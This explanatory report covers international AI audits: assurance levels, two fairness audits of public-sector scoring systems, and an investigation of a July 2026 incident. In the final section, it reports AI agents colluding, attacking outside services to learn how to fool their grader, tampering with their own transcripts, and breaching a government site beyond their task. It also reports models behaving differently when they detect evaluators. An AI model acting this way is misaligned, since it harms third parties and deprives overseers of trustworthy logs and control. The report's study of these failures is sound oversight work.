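# International audits of AI systems for safety, security and fairness

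## What an AI audit is and why countries would share one

An AI audit is a structured, independent examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, against a stated standard, and it produces documented findings. No global body yet has the power to conduct one. In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks United Nations members to explore an institution that could "enable verification".

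### Audits, tests, certificates and inspections

In AI, people use "audit" for anything from a journalist's analysis of court records to a months-long review of a company. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) limits the term to a systematic, independent evaluation that is based on evidence and usually checks compliance with rules set in advance. A familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, in which an outside accountant checks the books against accounting rules and signs an opinion.

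An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example by counting how many of a set of hacking problems the model solves. Similarly, a car crash test shows how one car crumples, but not whether the factory builds every car the same way. An auditor treats evaluation results as one input among several.

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or organisation meets a standard, such as the safety mark on a kettle. AI companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), auditors working to that standard check whether management processes exist, but the standard does not cover whether staff understand what they are managing. A customer therefore learns little from the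 certificate about what any particular model will do.

An inspection is a visit, often unannounced, to examine something directly at one point in time, as when a health officer walks through a restaurant kitchen.

Audits also differ by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as when a hotel chain sends staff to check its own rooms. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a supermarket inspects a cannery. A third-party auditor is independent of both the developer and the customer, like the accountant who signs off a listed company's books. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders seldom find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. International verification would have to be third-party, since its purpose is to convince people who do not trust the developer.

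### Safety, security and fairness

Safety here means freedom from harm caused by an AI system's own behaviour or by people misusing it. It is a safety failure when an AI agent deletes a customer's files or a chatbot helps someone make a chemical weapon. Security means protecting the system, its weights and its data from theft and tampering. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Fairness concerns whether a system's errors and decisions fall unequally on different groups of people. Verma and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, in which the news organisation ProPublica found bias against defendants of colour.

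Official usage of these terms varies. Britain's government testing body began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute, though much of its work concerns misuse and model behaviour, which count as safety in this report. The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI list safety, privacy and fairness as separate requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal for auditing AI developers, covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It has no separate category for fairness, so an auditor could follow the entire proposal without checking whether a system treats different groups equally.

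### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues write about frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. The lead organisation is AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI describes itself as a think tank and is not looking for audit clients. However, several co-authors work at organisations that earn money by testing models or insuring AI products and would gain from a larger audit market.

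Their main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given what the auditor saw and had to assume.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), a small team spends a few weeks, or perhaps a few months, on one system. The team has mostly "black-box" access, meaning it sends inputs and reads outputs, but it can also try several versions of the model, switch off some safety filters and read the model's written reasoning. The auditors see a few internal documents and talk to key staff. They take the company's statements largely at face value, and would miss an undisclosed system or any deliberate concealment. A typical finding is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.

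AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and costs a million dollars or more. The auditors get "grey-box" access, a partial view of the model's internals, along with samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and minutes of its decisions. They interview staff across departments, rerun some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. This is enough to expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

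An AAL-3 audit, which provides high assurance, runs for years. The auditors have "white-box" access to everything, including the weights, and may examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring continues between visits, and someone other than the company must pay the auditors. Anyone relying on the audit must still trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

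AAL-4, the very high assurance level, borrows methods from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade". Several independently chosen teams assume that the company is trying to cheat, so they make unannounced visits, take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, and rely on logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Such an audit could still fail because of evasion techniques that its designers haven't thought of or undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography. An audit at either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

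In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice at AAL-1. They cited as an early example a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to become workable by the middle of the year. Companies have since promised more access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). OpenAI made a similar pledge, and in November signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. Months of embedded work could plausibly amount to AAL-2. AAL-3 requires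 more than embedding evaluators, because its auditors choose for themselves where to look.

AAL-1 may be worth less than it appears. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims governments now ask for, and a finding from August 2026 gives this argument some support. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, so an evaluator is less likely to notice when it happens.

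The top two levels are out of reach for three reasons. First, an auditor at AAL-3 must be confident that they have missed nothing important, even something as small as an engineer turning off one safety feature or somebody leaving a data centre with the weights on a USB stick. Second, such changes take moments, so without constant monitoring a clean result one day doesn't guarantee a clean result the next. Third, the evidence that would satisfy a sceptic is often the information that a company or its government most wants to protect.

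Cryptography may eventually ease that last conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about a secret system while revealing nothing else, but such proofs still require too much computation for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out sealed-off hardware in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but so far only with small models that no customer uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on much the same problem, where ideas ranged from such proofs to analog sensors. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

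### Why the whole company, and why findings should expire

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still misjudge the company, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so auditors who examine only the flagship may miss a riskier model in use internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage once other software lets it chain many actions together. A company may also defend its public service well but leave the servers that hold its weights exposed, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors study models, computing hardware and the company's decision-making together.

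Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that auditors have to look at how a developer made a model, because an attacker can corrupt training data in ways that leave no visible trace in the finished model. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where nobody can judge safety from the end product alone.

The argument for letting audit findings expire is that developers change their systems constantly. A new tool or a looser filter can make last month's finding false even if the underlying model is the same. Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a new model and gained the ability to read images and then to produce them. A standard written for the original release would have been useless by the end of 2023. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on,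 such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, return after a major release or a serious incident, and leave the fastest-changing behaviour to automated monitoring. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

This makes an audit much more demanding than a test. Any government can buy access to a public chatbot and test it, but far fewer can make a foreign company give them access to its data centres and meeting minutes.

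### Reasons to share an audit, and reasons not to

An AI system can cause harm outside the country where its developer is based. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's law on frontier AI, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its release, and reports when a model does serious harm within their borders. It would be wasteful for each government to commission its own audit. Twenty AAL-2 audits of one developer would cost at least $20 million on the estimate above, but the money is probably a smaller problem than the shortage of qualified auditors and the need for the developer to show sensitive material to twenty teams. Manheim and colleagues cite medicines as a warning, because inconsistent national standards there have led to needless duplication, which has hurt low- and middle-income countries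 most.

Many states could not run such an audit. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, observes that too few institutions can test frontier AI independently, so governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. The criteria for national verification capacity in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include a law requiring outside assessment before use, an official evaluation or certification scheme, an accreditation body that covers AI, and published conclusions about specific systems.

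Countries may also share an audit because they distrust each other. A government that suspects a rival of cutting corners will discount that rival's own audits, however thorough they are. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 may one day be used to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

The most obvious objection to sharing audits is that each additional auditor is another way trade secrets or model weights might leak. Export controls may also bar foreign nationals from seeing some of the material. Another objection is slowness. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new global bodies, describes a concern that forums with very broad membership agree slowly and settle on the lowest common denominator.

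The AI industry or one powerful government would also have reason to capture a shared auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" whose board members several governments could appoint and remove. Capture can also happen more subtly, without anyone planning it. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

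Finally, governments disagree about values. *International AI Institutions* cites research showing that technical experts from rival powers, including China and the United States, readily work together on technical standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. If that pattern holds, countries should find security audits easier to share than fairness audits, because most of them want to prevent the theft of model weights but they differ a good deal over what counts as equal treatment.

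Komaitis accepts much of the case for sharing audits but rejects a single overseer. In his view, countries can share methods and results without sharing an auditor. He wants an evaluation in London to be comparable with one in Nairobi, where a researcher may notice problems with language or public services that people in Silicon Valley overlook.

### Five questions for any audit regime

Whoever designs an audit, of AI or of anything else, has to settle five things.

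1. Object: what does the auditor examine? It may be one model, a product, a whole company, or a government's system of regulation.
2. Standard: what does the auditor compare it with? For frontier AI this is a weak point. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing regulation, which mostly requires companies to have a safety policy of some kind. An auditor may end up checking a company against its own promises.
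3. Auditor: who does the work, who chooses them, and who pays?
4. Access: what may the auditor see, and whom may they question? Access alone settles little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) has it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and mainly needs people to talk to.
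5. Consequence: what happens after a bad finding? The company might lose a certificate, a contract or the right to sell, or it might merely have to put up with a critical report, if it has agreed to let anyone publish one.

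## Fairness: an audit of a national child-welfare scoring system

Many AI systems that significantly affect people's lives are fairly ordinary statistical models that ministries or hospitals run in the background. To check one for fairness, an auditor needs records of what happened to the people it scored and a standard for which differences between groups are acceptable. A determined funder can supply the records, but nobody has yet produced a standard that every country would accept.

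Both needs come up in an audit that Eticas carried out in 2019 and 2020. Gemma Galdon Clavell founded the organisation, which has examined algorithms for about a decade. The audit's findings became public only in July 2026, in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026).

### The commission and the unpublished report

The system belongs to a Latin American government and scores 3.9 million children. Every month it sends childhood offices in several pilot municipalities a list of the children to look at first, and it suggests an alert for any child in the top 5% of estimated risk. Its model uses 280 variables about the child, parents, siblings and household, drawn from seven official sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files.

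Eticas did the audit for the ministry responsible for family policy, at the urging of the international institution that had funded the system. Funders rarely ask for audits, and this one's backing gave the auditors broad access to data under a confidentiality agreement. They studied how the developers had chosen what to predict, how well the model performed at the threshold in use, and whether its predictions differed between groups. To compare groups, they ran Aequitas, a software toolkit for measuring bias, on the data the developers had set aside for testing.

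Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give no reason except that the institutions were free to decide. Eticas is still bound by confidentiality, so the 2026 account doesn't name the country, the ministry or the funder. The account is also an auditor's description of its own work, and outsiders can't check the figures while the full report remains secret.

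### What the auditors found

Officials presented the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model predicts whether the child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family. Eticas tested five candidate targets and concluded that this one had been chosen because the model could predict it best, although others were closer to the harm itself. Many children suffer serious violations of their rights and never enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of them. A caseworker who follows the list will therefore visit the children who most resemble past cases, and will probably miss those the state has always overlooked.

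The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still had higher predicted risk (1.0 on the audit's scale) than other children (0.78). Scores also rose as parents' schooling and municipal income fell, and variables like these can carry much of the same information as indigenous status. Leaving indigenous status out mainly made the gap harder to notice, because nobody could monitor it using the model's own variables.

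Some of the other disparities are harder to interpret. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. This gap may reflect missing data rather than leniency toward migrants, because many migrant children have no national identification number and hardly appear in the records. The model has 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers, and having any information about the mother roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk prediction. A relative's past contact with the protection agency multiplied that chance by almost nine. Danger may run in families to that extent, or the agency may keep returning to families it already knows.

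These ratios do not prove unfairness by themselves. If one group of children is in more danger, a good model should flag more of them. To check whether that is the case, an auditor would have to compare the predictions with actual harm, but the recorded outcome was whether the state separated a child from their family, which is not a direct measure of harm.

The system scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents every month, even though the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also give a disparity figure for 14- to 17-year-olds from the test data, but do not explain how it fits with this exclusion. The model also put heavy weight on some very rare facts, such as substance abuse by the mother, which the files showed in 0.3% of cases. Eticas recommended removing such signals from the statistical model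 and handling them with explicit rules. It does not know whether the ministry adopted this or any other recommendation, and assumes that the system is still running.

### The headline figure, worked through

The main measure of the model's quality was its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which was 0.94. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom the state later separated from their family than to a randomly chosen child whom it did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

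Three other figures matter more to a caseworker. Separation happens to roughly 3 children in 1,000, the system suggests alerts for the top 5%, and at the threshold in use it detects 73% of the separated children. For 100,000 children, these figures together give:

| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

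This arithmetic is illustrative. It assumes that all three figures hold for the same population, and the audit's actual counts are not public.

On these assumptions, the system flags 219 of the 300 children and misses 81. It also flags 4,781 children who stay with their families. Only about one flagged child in 23 is separated from their family, so an alert does not mean that separation is likely. Some of the 4,781 may well need help of another kind, so visiting them could still be useful.

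An AUC of 0.94 is compatible with the results in that table. It means that a separated child scores higher, on average, than 94% of the children who are not separated. The other 6%, nearly 6,000 children, score higher than she does, and the list has only 5,000 places.

The AUC does not depend on how rare separation is, so it is inexact to say, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard do, that rarity inflates it. If 30 in every 100 children were separated, and the model still detected 73% of them and still flagged 4.8% of the rest, the AUC could stay at 0.94, but about 87% of alerts would be right, instead of 4%.

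Eticas feared that caseworkers would hear "94 percent accurate" and overlook a child who had no alert. Plain accuracy would be no better a guide, since a system that never raised an alert would be right about 99.7% of children. Eticas recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead. That would be an improvement, but it leaves out the 4,781, and caseworkers need to know both.

### Robot Laura, an audit that did come out

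Eticas also audited Robot Laura, software that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be about to deteriorate. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it in full as *Robô Laura* (2021). Galdon Clavell and Magaard mostly call it a second-party audit, but one of their tables lists it as a third-party audit. The usual labels don't fit well because the bank neither developed the software nor was a hospital using it.

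The general version of the model was trained on data from about 121,000 stays in six hospitals. It uses a patient's age, sex, ward, length of stay and last five sets of vital signs to estimate the risk of death in hospital. Each hospital's medical team sets the threshold for high risk. Earlier research had found an AUC of 0.961 for the best method of this kind, against 0.697 for a standard early-warning chart, but had not examined whether the system worked equally well for different groups of patients.

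Eticas used 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. The model predicted more deaths than occurred. It predicted that 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women would die, while the actual rates were 17.4% and 12.3%. This was deliberate, because a hospital would rather check a healthy patient than miss a dying one. The model missed only 5 to 6% of cases.

The problem appeared when Eticas grouped patients by both age and sex. Among those aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of alerts for men were correct, compared with 39.3% for women. The rate of missed cases, in which a patient needed an alert but didn't get one, was also too high for women of that age. Its disparity ratio was 1.43, above the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that Eticas accepted. Eticas recommended warning hospital staff about these problems, recalibrating the model around its cut-off point, and publishing its error rates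 for each group.

There are fewer than 3,000 records, all from one hospital, so the figures for young patients may be based on few deaths. The accepted band matches the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978 for judging whether employers' selection tests were discriminatory. There is no obvious reason why a gap that is tolerable in hiring should also be tolerable in an intensive care alert, or why Brazil should use the same threshold as the United States.

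### Why one world standard for fairness is hard to write

An international body could try to settle such matters by defining equal treatment, but it would face a mathematical obstacle before any political one.

Equal precision and equal error rates both seem reasonable demands. Equal precision means that an alert should be equally likely to be right whichever group the child belongs to. Equal error rates mean that children in danger should be equally likely to be detected in every group, and that children who are safe should be equally likely to be falsely flagged. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 children in each group, 200 children in group A and 100 in group B come to harm. The model detects 60% of these children in each group.

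| | Group A | Group B, with equal precision | Group B, with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who come to harm | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| False alarms among safe children | 10% (80 of 800) | 4.4% (40 of 900) | 10% (90 of 900) |

For alerts to be right 60% of the time in both groups, the model can raise only 40 false alarms in group B, which makes safe children in group A more than twice as likely to be falsely flagged as safe children in group B. Raising 90 false alarms in group B would make the risk equal, but only 40% of alerts in that group would be right. No number of false alarms in group B would meet both conditions.

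Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, gave the general rule in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Write *p* for the share of a group that comes to harm. Then

false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate.

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different base rates (*p*), their false-alarm rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a model that never raises a false alarm. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that a score can meet all the conditions they considered only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The same conflict between measures explains how both sides could be right in the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica objected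 that error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the company behind COMPAS replied that precision was about equal.

This result does not explain every disparity between groups. Women in the Robot Laura data died less often than men, so some loss of precision for them was to be expected, but the formula does not require a model to miss more of the young women who are dying. A model can perform worse for one group on every measure, and an auditor can report this without choosing between definitions of fairness.

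Where the definitions of fairness conflict, the choice between them depends on what an alert leads to. Missing a child is the worse mistake if an alert brings the family money or a visiting nurse, but a false alarm is worse if it opens an inquiry that could end with the child's removal. Two countries with the same software could therefore reasonably choose differently. They would also have to trust their figures for *p*, which in the child-welfare case come from the state's own past decisions about which families to separate.

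### Different laws, different groups

Laws also differ on which groups to compare. The main American statute on discrimination at work covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. India's constitution lists caste. Researchers at LibTech India have broken down delays in public wage payments by caste, which an auditor working from the American list would not do.

Auditing a system for racial or ethnic bias requires data that the law sometimes restricts. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools that reports results by sex and by race or ethnicity. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not rest on ethnic or racial origin, so a French employer would ordinarily lack the information for New York's audit. European Union law restricts ethnic data more generally, with a narrow exception in its AI Act for correcting bias. Even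 where a state collects such data, auditors might not use it. Brazil's census asks people for their colour or race, but the Robot Laura audit measured differences only by sex and age.

As a compromise, Eticas proposed that the child-welfare system record indigenous and migrant status but use it only to evaluate the model, not as an input. This seems sensible if families trust that the data will be used only that way, but undocumented families may have good reason not to.

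### Auditing the process instead

An international body could leave fairness undefined and check only whether the developer looked for unequal effects and told people about them. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) takes roughly this approach. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Each party to the convention must ensure that AI respects equality "as provided under applicable international and domestic law", which lets each country keep its own list of protected groups. Each must also have measures to identify and reduce risks, with documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Where human rights law requires a remedy, people should get enough information to contest a decision.

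The convention covers public authorities and private firms acting for them, so it would cover a ministry that scores children. For other private firms, each party declares how it will meet its duty. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, the European Union will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to AI that protects their national security.

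Oversight is also national, with each party designating its own independent body to monitor compliance. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot send anyone to examine a system. The treaty is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union. Uruguay was the only Latin American signatory.

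The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a voluntary, four-part method for the practical work. A team first collects risk factors in the system's purpose, design and use. At this stage it also considers "zero questions", such as whether an existing process would do the job better and whether the data represent the population well enough. It may then consult people whom the system could affect. Next, it rates how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each possible harm is. Finally, it plans how to prevent or remedy the harms, and it revisits the analysis as circumstances change.

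A ministry that followed these steps honestly would have had a fair chance of noticing the missing migrant children. But users of HUDERIA may adopt only the parts they choose, and the authorities or the project team decide whether to rate harms with numbers or by judgement. The method sets no limit on error rates or gaps between groups, and it does not require anyone outside the project to rerun the analysis. A team could complete every step and report in good faith an AUC of 0.94 while its model still missed a quarter of the children.

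A stricter duty of disclosure would catch more. It could require the developer to state what the model predicts, how many cases it detects and how many false alarms it raises at the threshold in use, who was missing from the training data, and how the errors fall on each group that national law protects. An auditor could check these statements against the records without choosing between equal precision and equal error rates as the standard of fairness. The disclosures would have revealed the mislabelled target, the flattering headline figure and the scoring of teenagers the training data didn't cover. They would also have revealed the gap between indigenous and other children, if the law let somebody hold the data. The country would still have to decide whether that gap was acceptable.

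### Few audits, and who could require more

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published external audits and assessments from a ten-year period, covering AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. On the strictest definition, they counted perhaps ten to fifteen. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Latin America's public sector alone has at least 234 known algorithms. By comparison, a 2024 government study identified 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain.

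Auditors without a commission have had to find other ways to examine systems. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used published methodology to reconstruct a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta, and found that the training data was contaminated. In the city of Buenos Aires, experts gained access to the facial recognition system only through a constitutional lawsuit. They found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law limited searches to people on that list. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana but never got access.

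Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame this on a lack of demand more than a lack of skill. Few regulators in these regions require audits, and government AI institutes mostly study frontier models. They want funders to make independent evaluation a binding condition of funding, pay for it out of the deployment budget, and secure the right to publish by contract before there are any findings to suppress. By their estimate, about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year that goes specifically to AI for development, and as far as they know, none imposes such a condition. They point to medicine, where journal editors made trial registration a condition of publication in 2005. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, 57% reported a positive result before registration became compulsory and 8% did afterwards.

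Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, so it would gain from such a rule. The record it cites is largely its own work, including thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region for GIZ, the German development agency. Those assessments offer some support for the argument. Developers willingly shared their code and data when the funder asked, but a team that fixed every problem earned no certificate and no advantage in winning contracts, so it had little reason besides goodwill to fix them.

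Funders can set conditions only for the systems they pay for, and Brazil's national AI plan alone commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would put the same conditions into government procurement contracts, which would cover much of the rest. A legal duty does not guarantee that audits are published either. Fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York's hiring law published one. In the child-welfare case, a funder asked for an audit, but the report still disappeared. An institution that has paid for a system has its own reasons to keep quiet about its faults, so the right to publish is the most valuable condition, and probably the one funders will be slowest to accept.

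## Safety: the investigation of OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done, and their report came out within seven weeks, while the child-welfare audit took six years to reach the public. However, OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine, and it could remove almost any unpublished fact from their report.

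### The break-in

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and works through many steps by itself. OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into practice software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another, and several hundred eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face.

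According to Dubach (*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026), OpenAI's agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database at Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also got into accounts at four other online services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

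### Six days at OpenAI

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for the outside analysis. Two employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried it out with one researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the work. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

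METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. None of the questions was about whether OpenAI's conduct met a standard, so METR could describe what happened but could not say whether the company had passed or failed.

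The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. This was more access than AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, calls for, but their six days were much less than the months that AAL-2 takes.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show what attackers did but not what share of the agents became attackers. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler rule meant to include every agent that had used the main message board.

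METR then tested whether the new set was complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's traffic, although parts of many transcripts were missing. An auditor in any country could copy this check, but it still relies on the company to supply the messages that are sampled.

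### What METR concluded about scale and motive

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the exercise.

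METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In July The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's account as a break-in to steal solutions to the exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck with such tasks worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags, a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and went to Hugging Face for clues.

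The agents attacked another company to find out how they were being graded, which is a problem with the models and the exercises that better security wouldn't solve. If they had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have responded by securing the answers. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their peers on the board.

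At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found entries that showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All were small, obvious trials, but an auditor who relies on logs now has to consider whether the system under audit has altered them.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that caused most of the damage, so the investigators could not query it or rerun it to see whether it would do the same again. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset.

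By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored the message board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought such tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious errors. One copy missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third described an agent's malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed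 if the model had lied.

OpenAI also edited the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR could state at the top of the report whether anything important had been left out without explanation, and it stated that nothing had. Such a statement is useful because it lets readers know whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

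METR depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, it admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers could reasonably trust the counts but be more cautious about the tone, including the praise for OpenAI's openness.

### Victims abroad, and who could demand evidence

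The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. On 19 June, a week before it began, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one agency, it turned to the Medicare site and took both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

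Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and texts released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. Three days later, METR's investigators made their final visit to OpenAI, but their remit did not cover whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

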